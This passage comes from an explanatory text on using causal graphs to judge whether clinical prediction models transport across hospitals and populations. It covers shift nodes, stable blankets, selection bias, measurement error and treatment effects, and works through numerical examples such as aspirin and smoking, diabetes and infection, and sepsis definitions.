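Piccininni and colleagues concluded that, in some scenarios, a model with a single predictor is likely to transport better in the causal direction. This is weaker than the rule that the two Alzheimer's graphs suggest, which is to predict an outcome from its causes and never from its effects. It is also weaker than the proposal that Ploddi and colleagues attribute to the paper, that developers choose predictors only from the parents of the outcome. Piccininni and colleagues also recognised that the mechanism leading from the gene variant to the disease might differ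 between populations. They argued that the original model would then still be the best candidate, because the variant's frequency gives no information about how the mechanism has changed.

For prediction within one population, the same paper recommends the Markov blanket, which consists of the outcome's parents (its direct causes), its children (its direct effects) and the children's other parents. Once these are known, no other variable in the graph helps to predict the outcome. The researchers compared a model restricted to the Markov blanket with seven alternatives, one of which used only the parents, on 100,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 observations each. They concluded that the Markov blanket was the best set, but they tested each model on data from the same simulated population it was fitted to, so the result does not show which set would work in a new population.

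The outcome's parents are a stable set of predictors if every variable in the graph is recorded and no shift node points to the outcome. Any path from a shift node must then reach the outcome through one of its parents or one of its effects. Conditioning on the parents blocks every path that goes through a parent. A path that goes through an effect must contain a collider, where two arrows meet head to head, somewhere downstream of the outcome, because shift nodes have only outgoing arrows. That collider stays closed because none of the outcome's parents is downstream of the outcome.

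A true cause can be an unstable predictor when other variables are missing from the records. Suppose a model predicts stomach bleeding, which both aspirin and smoking make more likely, and smoking is again unrecorded. Without aspirin, the risk of bleeding is 2% for non-smokers and 6% for smokers, and aspirin doubles both figures. Half the patients smoke, and the two hospitals prescribe aspirin as before. In hospital 1, the risk is 10.4% for patients on aspirin and 2.8% for the others. In hospital 2, it is 5.6% and 5.2%. Aspirin doubles each patient's risk in both hospitals, but a model trained in hospital 1 would predict nearly four times the risk for patients on aspirin, while a model trained in hospital 2 would predict almost the same risk with or without it.

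This happens because using aspirin as a predictor opens the path S → aspirin ← smoking → bleeding. Leaving aspirin out does not help, because the path S → aspirin → bleeding is then open, and the average risk is 6.6% in hospital 1 and 5.4% in hospital 2. No set of predictors is stable in this example. In general, a cause of the outcome is an unstable predictor if the process that determines it differs between populations and it shares an unrecorded cause with the outcome.

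Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, gives a broader condition. When some variables are hidden, shifts should leave alone both the outcome's own process and its "district", which contains every recorded variable linked to the outcome by a chain of hidden common causes. Aspirin is in the outcome's district in both the bleeding example and the lung cancer example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Xiang shows that a stable set can sometimes exist when shifts reach the district. The empty set is stable in this way in the lung cancer example.

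A cause can also be unstable because it works through an unrecorded step. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a model that predicted death from pneumonia. Its developers trained it on hospital patients to help decide whom to admit. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. The path is asthma → intensive care → death, with a shift node on intensive care. Without a record of who went to intensive care, nothing blocks the path from the shift node to death. If the data included this, the risk of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would be stable. But a model for deciding on admission has to predict before anyone knows where the patient will be treated.

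### When effects of the outcome are safe to keep

An effect of the outcome can stay in the model if every shift reaches the outcome only through recorded causes that are also in the model. Joining the two Alzheimer's graphs gives an example:

S → APOE ε4 → Alzheimer's → high tau

With the earlier numbers, a model that uses only tau is unstable, because high tau means a 50% risk in one population and a 35% risk in the other. Adding the gene variant blocks the path from the shift node, so the risks are the same in both populations. For people with high tau, the risk is 63% for carriers and 31% for non-carriers. For people without high tau, it is 10% for carriers and 3% for non-carriers. The rule of using only causes would have kept the variant and dropped tau, so the model could have predicted only two risks, 30% for carriers and 10% for non-carriers.

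The recorded causes can include causes of the effect. In the lung cancer example, the shift is in aspirin use, which affects chest pain but not cancer. Chest pain becomes safe to use as a predictor once the model includes both smoking and aspirin.

Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, turn this into a general rule for graphs in which the predictors and the outcome have no hidden common causes and the process that generates the outcome does not shift. The analyst first discards every effect of the outcome that a shift acts on directly. Everything downstream of those effects is discarded too, because conditioning on a descendant of a collider also opens the path. From the remaining predictors, the analyst takes the smallest set that makes the others uninformative about the outcome. This set, which Pfister and colleagues call the stable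 blanket, contains at least the direct causes of the outcome and at most the Markov blanket. They prove that, among regressions that generalise to unseen populations, the one based on this set has the smallest mean squared error.

They also give a small model that shows what happens when a developer keeps an effect that should have gone. A cause X1 produces the outcome, and the outcome produces an effect X2, which also depends on a quantity I that varies between environments:

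Y = X1 + noise

X2 = Y + I + noise

X1 and each noise term have variance 1. In an environment where I is 0, the best prediction from both variables is the average of X1 and X2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. Predicting from the cause, X1, alone has an error of 1. If I changes to c in a new environment, the two-variable model's predictions shift by c/2 and its error becomes 0.5 + c²/4, while the error of the X1 model stays at 1. The unstable two-variable model is therefore better only if the shift is smaller than about 1.4. At c = 4, its error is 4.5.

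Training on several environments reduces the problem but does not solve it. If the developers pool data from environments in which I varies, ordinary regression gives X2 a weight of 1/(2 + Var(I)). The weight falls from 0.5 when I does not vary to 0.1 when its variance is 8, but it never reaches zero.

### When the outcome itself shifts

No set of predictors is stable if a shift node points to the outcome. The path from the shift node to the outcome is a single arrow, so it contains no variable for the model to condition on. The change in the definition of sepsis creates such an arrow for any model that predicts a recorded diagnosis of sepsis. Adding predictors may make such a model more accurate in the source population but cannot make it stable. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that graph surgery can sometimes still find a stable prediction in this case.

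A shift in an unrecorded cause of the outcome has the same effect. If smoking is unrecorded and its frequency varies between hospitals, the lung cancer model loses its only stable set of predictors. The average cancer risk is 20% when half the patients smoke and 14% when a fifth do.

### Marking single arrows as unstable

A shift node marks everything that produces a variable as liable to change, which may be more than the analyst believes. For example, doctors may decide whether to order a blood test based on suspected sepsis and the patient's age, and two hospitals may differ only in how strongly suspected sepsis prompts the test. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) marks such differences on the arrows instead. An arrow is unstable if the strength of its influence may change, or if the whole process producing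 the variable at its head may change. In the second case, every arrow into the variable is unstable. If the variable has no parents, the analyst adds a node that stands for its mechanism and marks the arrow from that node. The notation also covers shifts that only change a variable's average, as when one hospital's heart monitors read ten beats per minute too high.

They then define an unstable path as one that contains at least one unstable arrow. Their theorem is that P(Y | Z) is stable if no unstable path from Z to Y is open and the mechanism producing Y is stable. They apply it to a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Hospital departments differ in their patients' pneumonia rates and in the style of their images, such as the orientation and colouring. The arrow from department to style is unstable because it depends on equipment and protocols. If nobody records the department,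 a model that uses the image and its style has an open unstable path, style ← department → pneumonia. Including the department in the model blocks this path. The graph has the same shape as the one in the aspirin example, with department in place of smoking, style in place of aspirin, and the X-ray in place of chest pain.

A set of predictors can meet the theorem's condition as worded and still be unstable, because a shift can affect the outcome without passing through any of the predictors. Suppose a model predicts lung cancer from asbestos exposure alone, and smoking, which is unrelated to asbestos exposure, is less common in the target population. The only path from asbestos to cancer is one stable arrow, so the condition is met. But the cancer risk at each level of exposure will be lower in the target population, because fewer people there smoke.

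The paper's proof uses a broader condition, which excludes any open unstable path to the outcome, wherever it starts. This condition rules out the asbestos model, but it is stricter than necessary. In the aspirin example, the average cancer risk is the same in both hospitals, but the condition would rule out even the empty set because the path aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer is open and contains an unstable arrow.

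An analyst can avoid both problems by adding a shift node that points to the variable at the head of each unstable arrow, as in the first step of the proof. Testing for d-separation from the shift nodes then gives the right answer in both examples. This translation treats a change in one arrow like a change in the variable's whole process, so marking single arrows does not add any stable sets of predictors. Marking them is useful when the analyst wants to keep an unstable variable and remove only the part of its behaviour that varies. Conditioning cannot do this because it can only block whole paths, and it often blocks stable paths along with the unstable ones.

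## Checking how people entered the data

Predictors that pass the stability test can still give wrong risks, because the test concerns whole populations and developers rarely have data on a whole population. They usually have data on inpatients, volunteers, or people who had a particular test. If these people differ from everyone else, the relation between predictors and outcome in the data may not hold even in the source population.

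An analyst represents how people entered the data with a sampling node, which equals 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. Arrows point to it from whatever affects a person's chance of entering. Everyone in the training data has the value 1, so developers necessarily condition on the node, and their model estimates P(Y | X, sampled) instead of P(Y | X).

Sampling nodes and shift nodes are easy to confuse because the literature calls both "selection" and often labels both S, but their arrows point in opposite directions. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* explains that arrows out of a selection node mean that the populations differ, while arrows into it mean that sampling has distorted the dataset, and that one diagram can contain both. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) similarly distinguish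 how the world generates data from how researchers gather them. The lung cancer model already has the arrow S → aspirin. If the dataset covered only patients who had a chest scan, and doctors ordered scans mainly for patients with chest pain, the graph would also need the arrow chest pain → sampled.

### How sampling changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the risk among people who have predictor values x and are in the data:

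P(Y=1 | x, sampled) = P(sampled | Y=1, x) · P(Y=1 | x) / P(sampled | x)

The same equation holds for Y=0, with the same denominator. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves the odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

odds(Y=1 | x, sampled) = odds(Y=1 | x) · P(sampled | Y=1, x) / P(sampled | Y=0, x)

The last fraction is the sampling ratio. It measures how much more likely people with the disease are to enter the data than people without it who have the same predictor values. Its effect on the model depends on whether it equals 1, equals another constant, or varies with x.

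If entry depends only on the model's predictors, the ratio is 1 and P(Y | X) is unchanged. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses melanoma from pictures of skin lesions, with biopsy results as the outcome. Doctors take a biopsy only if the lesion looks suspicious, so the dataset contains too many suspicious lesions, but the probability of melanoma given the picture is still correct. This would no longer hold if doctors also considered something the picture does not show, such as a patient's report that a mole had grown.

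This kind of sampling still leaves gaps. Doctors rarely or never biopsy harmless-looking lesions, so the model has to extrapolate to them. Importance weighting can give more influence to kinds of patients who are scarce in the data, but not to kinds who are absent. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the example of a heart failure dataset that contains only men, which no weighting can make representative of both sexes.

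If entry depends only on the outcome, the ratio P(sampled | Y=1) / P(sampled | Y=0) is the same for everyone. Suppose a registry includes 50% of the people who have a disease and 5% of those who do not. The ratio is 10, so a person with a true risk of 10% (odds of 1/9) has odds of 10/9 in the registry, or a risk of 53%. Every patient's risk is too high in the registry, but the ranking of patients by risk does not change.

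A logistic model is easy to correct for this, because it works on the log of the odds:

log odds = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Multiplying everyone's odds by 10 adds log 10, or 2.3, to the intercept a and doesn't change the coefficients. Subtracting 2.3 from the intercept gives the correct risks, provided the logistic model fits the population.

Case-control studies, which recruit people with and without a disease separately, are the classic example of this type of sampling. Castro and colleagues warn that developers can cause the same effect by training on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, a common way of handling rare diseases.

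Developers cannot work out the ratio from the registry alone. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) prove this in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* by constructing two populations that produce identical data. In the registry example, a recorded risk of 53% could come from a true risk of 10% and a ratio of 10, or from a true risk of 53% and a registry that everyone is equally likely to enter. Developers can calculate the ratio if they know how common the disease is in the population. By the odds formula without predictors, the ratio equals the odds of disease in the data divided by the odds in the population. If half the people in the data have the disease and 1 in 11 people in the population do, the odds are 1 and 0.1, and the ratio is 10.

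### When diabetes seems to protect against infection

If entry depends on both a predictor and the outcome, the sampling ratio can vary from patient to patient. Suppose that in a community 10% of people have a certain infection, whether or not they have diabetes. The local hospital admits 5% of people with neither condition, 20% of those with diabetes only, 50% of those with the infection only, and 60% of those with both. Developers train a model on the inpatients:

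| | Admitted, with infection | Admitted, without infection | Infection risk among inpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with diabetes | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 25% |
| 1,000 people without diabetes | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 53% |

Diabetes seems to halve the risk of infection among inpatients, although it doesn't affect infection. This happens because diabetes and infection both affect whether someone is sampled, which makes sampling a collider (diabetes → sampled ← infection). Diabetes is itself a reason to be in hospital, so many inpatients with diabetes have no infection. Inpatients without diabetes usually have some other reason to be there, and infection is a common one. Infection makes people with diabetes 3 times as likely to be sampled (0.6/0.2) and people without diabetes 10 times as likely (0.5/0.05), so no single change to the intercept can correct both risks.

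*The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) shows that conditioning on admission, a collider, makes two of its causes look negatively associated if both raise the chance of admission and their effects on that chance add up. If the effects multiply instead, the false association disappears, as Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) note in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*. If the same four groups had admission probabilities of 1%, 4%, 10% and 40%, infection would multiply the chance of admission by 10 with or without diabetes, and 53% of admitted patients would be infected whether or not they had diabetes. If the hospital instead admitted 60% of people with both conditions, infection would multiply the chance by 15 for people with diabetes, and diabetes would appear to raise the risk of infection. An analyst who knows only that both conditions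 lead to admission cannot tell which way the model will err.

### Sampling on something outside the model

The association can also change when entry depends on neither the outcome nor any predictor. Dockès and colleagues simulate a model that estimates the volume of a tumour from a CT image. The image also depends on the dose of contrast agent, a dye that makes tissue show up on the scan, and patients who received a low dose are less likely to enter the training data:

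tumour volume → image ← dose → sampled

The dose is unrelated to the tumour's volume, but the model conditions on the image, which is a collider, and this links the two. In the simulation, the image value is the volume plus the dose plus noise. Without the noise, an image value of 10 means a volume of 6 if the dose was 4, and a volume of 8 if the dose was 2. A model trained mostly on patients given the higher dose would therefore underestimate tumour volume in patients given the lower dose. Adding the dose to the model as a predictor blocks the path.

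Exclusion criteria can cause the same problem. Dockès and colleagues discuss a 2017 competition to predict from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The people scanned had to be smokers without recent medical problems such as pneumonia. Pneumonia also affects the scan, so the graph is the one above with pneumonia in place of dose. A model trained without pneumonia cases might predict cancer from the marks pneumonia leaves. Adding pneumonia as a predictor would not help, because nobody in the data had it.

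### Hospitals, volunteers and tests

Many clinical models are built from hospital data, and general practitioners may want to use them. Butler and colleagues note that hospital patients have often already been selected, for example by a general practitioner's referral. If practitioners referred patients based only on symptoms in the model, its predicted risks would also be right for patients who were not referred. In practice, referral probably also depends on how ill the patient looks, which may not be in the records.

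A new intercept also does not correct for the difference in disease stage between hospitals and general practice. Suppose a symptom occurs in 40% of people with early disease, 80% of people with late disease and 10% of healthy people, and that half of all cases are early. In the community, 60% of people with the disease have the symptom, and the odds of disease are 13.5 times as high in people with the symptom as in people without it. In a hospital dataset that contains only late cases, and healthy people included regardless of their symptoms, the odds are 36 times as high. The hospital model therefore gives the symptom too much weight, even after its developers adjust it for the lower frequency of disease in general practice.

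One solution is to develop separate models for general practice. *Clinical decision rules in primary care* describes a widely used example, the Oudega rule for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg), but reports that general practitioners regularly use only a few such rules.

Volunteers are more likely than others to be educated, health-conscious non-smokers. Griffith and colleagues describe a study based on a COVID-19 symptom app. Users taking ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely to report an infection. In an earlier, smaller version of the data, the odds were more than four times as high. Among users who had been tested, the drugs seemed mildly protective. The study's researchers found that non-random sampling was enough to explain the association. People on these drugs may be more likely to use the app because they worry more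 about their health, and people with symptoms may be more likely to remember to report.

When the outcome is known only for people who had a test, the decision to test determines who enters the data. Early in the pandemic, British hospitals and clinics mostly tested health workers and people with severe symptoms. Griffith and colleagues simplify this by assuming that health workers are tested whatever their symptoms and everyone else is tested only if severely ill. Health workers in the data would then seem to have milder disease than other people, even if their exposure to the virus made their disease worse.

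Testing also depends on many less obvious things. When Griffith and colleagues examined UK Biobank, a large British health study, 1,410 of its 486,967 participants had data on COVID-19 tests. Having had a test was associated with 811 of 2,556 recorded characteristics, including frailty, medication, air pollution and ancestry. Any of these 811 could therefore seem to predict infection among the people tested even if it does not predict infection in the whole cohort.

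Griffith and colleagues also examined how easily sampling could create a result like the reported protective effect of smoking against COVID-19. They assumed smoking had no effect on infection and smokers made up 27% of the population but 5% of the sample. They then varied how strongly infection, alone and in combination with smoking, affected a person's chance of being in the sample. In 40% of the combinations they tried, smoking seemed to at least double or halve the odds of infection.

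Testing a model on a second dataset may not expose such errors. Dockès and colleagues point out that if people with severe symptoms are hard to recruit everywhere, independent datasets will all have the same distortion.

### When the target has the same filter

Sampling does no harm if the people on whom clinicians will use the model were selected in the same way. The inpatient model is right about the hospital's own inpatients, among whom people with diabetes do have a lower risk of infection, even though it is wrong about the community. Griffith and colleagues expect a model that predicts positive COVID-19 tests in London to work in the north-east of England if people in both places get tested for the same reasons. It would do worse at predicting who is infected among people who have not been tested.

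If the filter differs between hospitals, the graph needs a shift node that points to the sampling node:

S → sampled ← infection

Suppose a second hospital treats diabetes in an outpatient clinic, and so admits only 5% of people who have diabetes without an infection. Of 1,000 people with diabetes in its area, it admits 60 with an infection and 45 without, so the infection risk for an inpatient with diabetes is 57%, compared with 25% in the first hospital. The disease, its frequency and the effect of diabetes are the same in both places. To test predictors for use on inpatients, the analyst must therefore include the sampling node among the known variables. This opens the path above, which contains no predictor that could block it.

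Subbaswamy and Saria describe a similar case with their meningitis model. A local clinic for chronic conditions treats many people who take beta blockers, so those without meningitis rarely come to the hospital and are underrepresented in the hospital's data. This opens the path beta blockers → sampled ← meningitis. Their procedure deletes both beta blockers and blood pressure, as it did when smoking was the problem.

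### Recovering the population's risks

Bareinboim and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, developers can recover P(Y | X) from the sampled data alone if and only if the predictors d-separate the outcome from the sampling node. If a path remains open, no statistical method and no amount of data from the same source will help. The inpatient records in the diabetes example would look the same if they came from a random sample of a community where diabetes really did protect against infection.

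Outside data can help if the developers know how infection leads to admission. Suppose doctors do not know who is infected and decide on admission from diabetes and fever:

infection → fever → sampled ← diabetes

Fever occurs in 80% of infected people and 10% of others, and admission now depends on fever instead of infection, with the same probabilities as before. Among inpatients, 19% of people with diabetes and 32% of people without it are infected, so the false association remains. It disappears once fever is known, because the infection risk is 47% with fever and 2.4% without it, whether or not a person has diabetes or is in the hospital. A model that includes fever therefore works both in the hospital and in the community.

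If the model has to make predictions without knowing about fever, the developers can average over it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this works for any set of variables C that, together with the predictors, d-separates the outcome from the sampling node:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, sampled) · P(c | x)

The first factor comes from the hospital. The second, how often people with and without diabetes have a fever, must come from an unbiased source, such as a community survey, which does not need to test anyone for infection. Here 17% of people in each group have a fever, which gives a risk of 0.17 × 47% + 0.83 × 2.4%, or 10%, the correct figure.

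The direct causes of entry form a suitable set whenever someone can measure them in the population along with the predictors. If one of the causes is hard to measure, other sets can work. Bareinboim and colleagues do not prove that outside data help only in these situations. If doctors admit patients because of the infection, however, no suitable set exists, because the arrow runs straight from the outcome to the sampling node. The developers would then need either the admission probabilities or infection tests on a sample of the community.

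The variables that repair a prediction may differ from those that repair an estimate of a treatment's effect. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, consider a study of COVID-19 vaccination that has data only on people who chose to have a test:

vaccination ← caution → sampled ← exposure → infection

Cautious people are more likely to get both the vaccine and a test, and people exposed to someone with symptoms are more likely to get tested and to be infected. Adjusting for caution is enough to estimate the vaccine's effect among the people tested. Estimating its effect or predicting infection in everyone requires adjusting for exposure, because exposure makes infection more common among people who get tested. Mathur and Shpitser also assume that the analyst doesn't adjust for anything the treatment affects. This would rule out adjusting for fever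 in a vaccine study, since a vaccine that prevents infection also prevents fever, but a prediction model can use fever.

Another approach is inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of people who seldom enter the data. To calculate the weights, developers need data on people who did not enter. UK Biobank has such data for the participants without a test, but Griffith and colleagues point out that it lacks information on important reasons for testing, such as symptoms. Weighting also requires that everyone in the population has some chance of entering and that developers correctly model what determines that chance. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, a simulation study of a method for estimating effects from genetic data, found that moderate selection often did limited harm. In those cases, weighting with the wrong model of entry could be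 worse than not correcting for selection.

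## Checking how variables are measured and how patients are treated

A dataset can include the right people and still mislead, because its values also depend on how staff measured and treated patients. Two hospitals may record different values for identical patients. To allow for this, the analyst draws a variable's true and recorded values as separate nodes, and adds a shift node to the recorded value if the hospitals may record it differently.

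Butler and colleagues mention models that developers train on body mass index (BMI) measured in a clinic, but that clinicians then use where patients report their own height and weight. If the outcome is diabetes, the graph is:

S → recorded BMI ← true BMI → diabetes

Even if true BMI affects the risk of diabetes in the same way everywhere, a model that uses recorded BMI is unstable, because recorded BMI is a collider and conditioning on it opens the path from the shift node to diabetes. Conditioning on true BMI would block the path, but only the recorded value is available.

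### What a noisier reading does to a prediction

A small linear example shows the size of the problem. Suppose an outcome Y rises by 1 unit on average for each unit of a predictor X, and X has a variance of 1. The hospital records X plus a random error that is unrelated to X and Y and averages zero, which statisticians call classical error. If developers regress Y on the recorded value, the slope they get is

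cov(recorded X, Y) / var(recorded X) = 1 / (1 + error variance)

The error is unrelated to Y, so it does not change the numerator, but it adds to the denominator. The slope is 0.8 if the error variance is 0.25, and 0.5 if it is 1. In the second case, half of the variance in the readings is error, so a patient whose reading is 2 units above the mean has a true value only 1 unit above it on average.

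Now suppose developers train the model in a hospital with an error variance of 0.25 and clinicians use it in one with an error variance of 1. For readings 2 units above and below the mean, the model predicts 1.6 and −1.6, but the right predictions are 1.0 and −1.0. Its predictions are right on average but too extreme at both ends. If the hospitals are swapped, the model predicts 1.0 for the higher reading, where 1.6 is right.

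Each hospital's own model is well calibrated despite the measurement error, because its slope already allows for the usual amount of error. The model fails only when that amount changes.

Measurement error also makes a model that uses a cause less stable when the mix of patients changes. If the shift node points to true BMI, a model that used true BMI would be stable. Recorded BMI is a descendant of true BMI, so conditioning on it leaves the path S → true BMI → diabetes open. In the linear example, suppose both hospitals have an error variance of 1, but true values are 1 unit higher on average in the second. If a patient at the second hospital has a reading 2 units above the first hospital's mean, that reading is 1 unit above the second's. On average, half of that 1 unit is error, so the patient's expected true value is 1.5 units above the first hospital's mean. The first hospital's model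 predicts 1.0, although the instruments and the biology are the same in both places.

### Experiments with changed measurements

The error calculation concerns calibration. For discrimination, Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability*, derived an expression that links the measurement of a continuous predictor to the AUC. A common approximation, which assumes that readings follow a normal distribution among both cases and non-cases, is

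AUC = Φ( (mean in cases − mean in non-cases) / √(variance in cases + variance in non-cases) )

Suppose a measurement is normally distributed with a variance of 0.5 in both cases and non-cases, and averages 1 unit higher in cases. The AUC is then Φ(1), or 0.84, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Adding random error with a variance of 0.5 doubles the variance in each group and lowers the AUC to 0.76. A meter that reads 10 units too high for everyone does not change the AUC, but it makes every predicted risk wrong. If staff record values 0.5 units too high for cases and correctly for everyone else, the AUC rises from 0.84 to 0.93.

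Pajouheshnia and colleagues reached the same general conclusions and illustrated them with D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, in patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis. They found that differences in measurement can lower or even raise a model's AUC in a new setting, and that the direction of the change becomes harder to predict as the differences become more complex.

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, examined calibration as well. They simulated 432 scenarios, each with 2,000 patients for developing a logistic model and 2,000 for testing it, and repeated the test 10,000 times. The patients came from the same population in both steps, so only the measurement differed. For models with one predictor and purely random error, the average results were:

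| Readings in the new setting | AUC in development | AUC in the new setting | Calibration slope in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Equally noisy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| More precise | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.11 |

A slope of 3.11 means the predicted risks are much too close to the average. A hospital that bought better equipment could therefore rank its patients better than the developers did and still give them badly wrong risk estimates. Anyone who checked only the AUC would conclude the model had improved. When Luijken and colleagues added a constant to every reading, the model overestimated risk but ranked patients as well as before.

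These slopes come from large differences in error, whose standard deviation was up to twice that of the predictor. The damage was also smaller when the model had a second predictor that was measured the same way in both settings.

Measurement errors can also depend on the outcome. Once a model is in use, doctors may weigh the patients they are worried about and ask the others for their weight. In the graph, this adds an arrow from the outcome, or from the doctor's suspicion of it, to the recorded predictor. In one of the simulations, the predictor was measured with more error in cases than in non-cases during development, but not in the new setting. The AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.71 in the new setting, where the calibration slope was 1.86.

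Real changes in measurement may be smaller. In *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) tested nine real changes in three clinical datasets, applying each in both directions. They again used the same patients to develop and test the models.

One model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It caps the diameter of the tumour's largest solid part at 50 mm. When researchers left out the cap in data on 5,914 women, as a careless user might, the calibration slope fell to 0.71 while the AUC fell by less than 0.01.

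A second model estimates whether a patient with colorectal cancer carries a mutation for Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of cancer. It uses the number of relatives who have had the disease. When the researchers left out relatives more distant than parents, siblings and children, the actual odds of a mutation were on average about 1.5 times the predicted odds.

The largest change was in a pregnancy model that uses levels of the hormone hCG. When the model was developed on blood samples and applied to urine samples, its calibration slope was 0.50 and its AUC fell by 0.08. This dataset had only 75 patients, and the 95% interval for the slope was 0.22 to 0.91.

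When the researchers refitted each model to the alternative measurement, it performed about as well as before, except with the urine samples. A cheap or imprecise measurement can therefore be good enough if developers and users share it. For the same reason, Luijken and colleagues prefer matching measurements during data collection to correcting for error statistically. In the linear example, correcting the slope for measurement error would give the true effect, 1. But in the hospital with an error variance of 1, the corrected model would score a reading 2 units above the mean as 2.0, which is further from the right answer of 1.0 than the uncorrected model's 1.6.

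The effects were larger for predictors that were strongly related to the outcome and for pairs of measurements that agreed less closely, but the researchers found the exact effect hard to anticipate. All of these studies used outcomes that were either present or absent. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* notes that models that predict when an event will happen had received too little attention, as had the step from testing a model to using it.

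Before deployment, developers can measure a sample of the new hospital's patients using both the original procedure and the hospital's own. They can then see how the two readings differ without waiting for outcomes, although they cannot detect errors that depend on the outcome this way. The results can help them decide whether to ask the hospital to adopt the original procedure.

### When hospitals record the outcome differently

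The outcome also has a true and a recorded version:

S → recorded diagnosis ← disease

Suppose hospital 1 records the diagnosis in 90% of people who have a disease, hospital 2 in 60%, and both record it wrongly in 2% of people without it. For patients with a true risk of 30%, the chance of a recorded diagnosis is 28% in hospital 1 (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7) and 19% in hospital 2. A model trained on hospital 1's records would appear to overestimate risk in hospital 2, although patients with the same predictor values are equally likely to be ill in both. Recalibrating the model to hospital 2's records would make its estimates of true risk less accurate.

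In this example the recording rates depend only on whether a patient has the disease, so the ranking of patients does not change. A new definition can change the ranking too. An infected patient with a fever and a fast pulse but no failing organs could have sepsis under Sepsis-2 but not under Sepsis-3. Fever was one of the signs that Sepsis-2 counted, so the old definition put an arrow straight from fever to the recorded diagnosis:

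fever → recorded sepsis ← S

A model trained on the older diagnoses weights fever by how strongly it predicts those diagnoses, so it will give fever too much weight if the target hospital uses Sepsis-3. Two hospitals that both use Sepsis-3 may still apply it differently. Butler and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which subtle variations in the Sepsis-3 definition markedly changed how well models performed.

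### Variables that record what staff did

Many predictors in electronic health records describe what staff did for a patient. Van Calster and colleagues point out that developers increasingly use the timing and type of drug and laboratory test orders as predictors, and that these vary between clinicians and regions. An order reflects the patient's condition, the doctor's judgement of it and local habit, and only the first is likely to be the same in another hospital.

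Suppose that 10% of patients have sepsis, and that doctors in one hospital order a blood test when they suspect it, testing 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. A tested patient then has a 47% chance of sepsis before the result is known. In a hospital that tests everyone on admission, the chance is 10%, because having had the test gives no information. A model trained in the first hospital learns its doctors' ordering habits if it uses "tested" as a predictor, or if missing results are filled in a way that reveals who was not tested.

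Prescriptions work in the same way. The dementia model that Butler and colleagues describe has the graph:

S → donepezil ← neurodegeneration → severe dementia

Neurodegeneration is unrecorded, so conditioning on the prescription opens the path, just as it does for aspirin and smoking. Suppose that 30% of patients have advanced neurodegeneration, and that 60% of these and 10% of the others will have severe dementia within two years. One clinic prescribes donepezil to 80% of patients with advanced neurodegeneration and 10% of the others. Another prescribes it to 80% of everyone. The risks of severe dementia are:

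| | Clinic that prescribes late | Clinic that prescribes early |
|---|---|---|
| On donepezil | 49% | 25% |
| Not on donepezil | 14% | 25% |

In the second clinic, a model from the first would predict twice the actual risk for patients on donepezil and too low a risk for those not taking it. Butler and colleagues accept that developers could keep the prescription in the model if prescribing differs less between clinics. The size of the difference is hard to know in advance, so they suggest stress-testing the model against a range of prescribing policies.

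The best-known example of this problem is the pneumonia model in which asthma appeared to protect patients from dying. Its developers noticed the pattern because one of their methods produced rules that people could read. They rejected their most accurate models, neural networks, as too risky for real patients. In their graph, Subbaswamy and colleagues attribute the pattern to intensive care alone.

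The doctors on the project gave a longer explanation, and a more tentative one. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, they thought that people with asthma probably also pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. This adds a second path:

asthma → intensive care → death

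asthma → earlier arrival → death

Recording intensive care blocks only the first path. The second, through early arrival, does no harm if people with asthma arrive early everywhere. But if how early they arrive depends on distance to the hospital or the cost of care, arrival time needs a shift node, and a model that omits arrival time will be unstable even if it includes intensive care. Nobody in this account tested how much each path contributed, so developers who want to rely on the simpler graph would have to check arrival times first.

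Treatment after the prediction also matters, even if it is not a predictor. Suppose that certain patients have a 20% risk of a heart attack without treatment, and that a drug halves it. Where doctors prescribe the drug to a quarter of these patients, 17.5% will have a heart attack, and where they prescribe it to three quarters, 12.5% will. The shift node points to a treatment that comes between the predictors and the outcome, and nothing known at the time of prediction can block the path:

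S → later treatment → heart attack

Developers often lack the information to judge this. In the doctoral thesis *Prognostic research in treated populations*, Pajouheshnia (2018) reviewed 302 articles and found that nearly a third of studies reporting prognostic models for cardiovascular disease gave no information about treatment. None reported treatments that began after the prediction. Pajouheshnia also reviewed 112 external validations of three well-known cardiovascular models and found that the models generally overestimated risk. Treatment could explain some of this, but so could the disease becoming less common overall.

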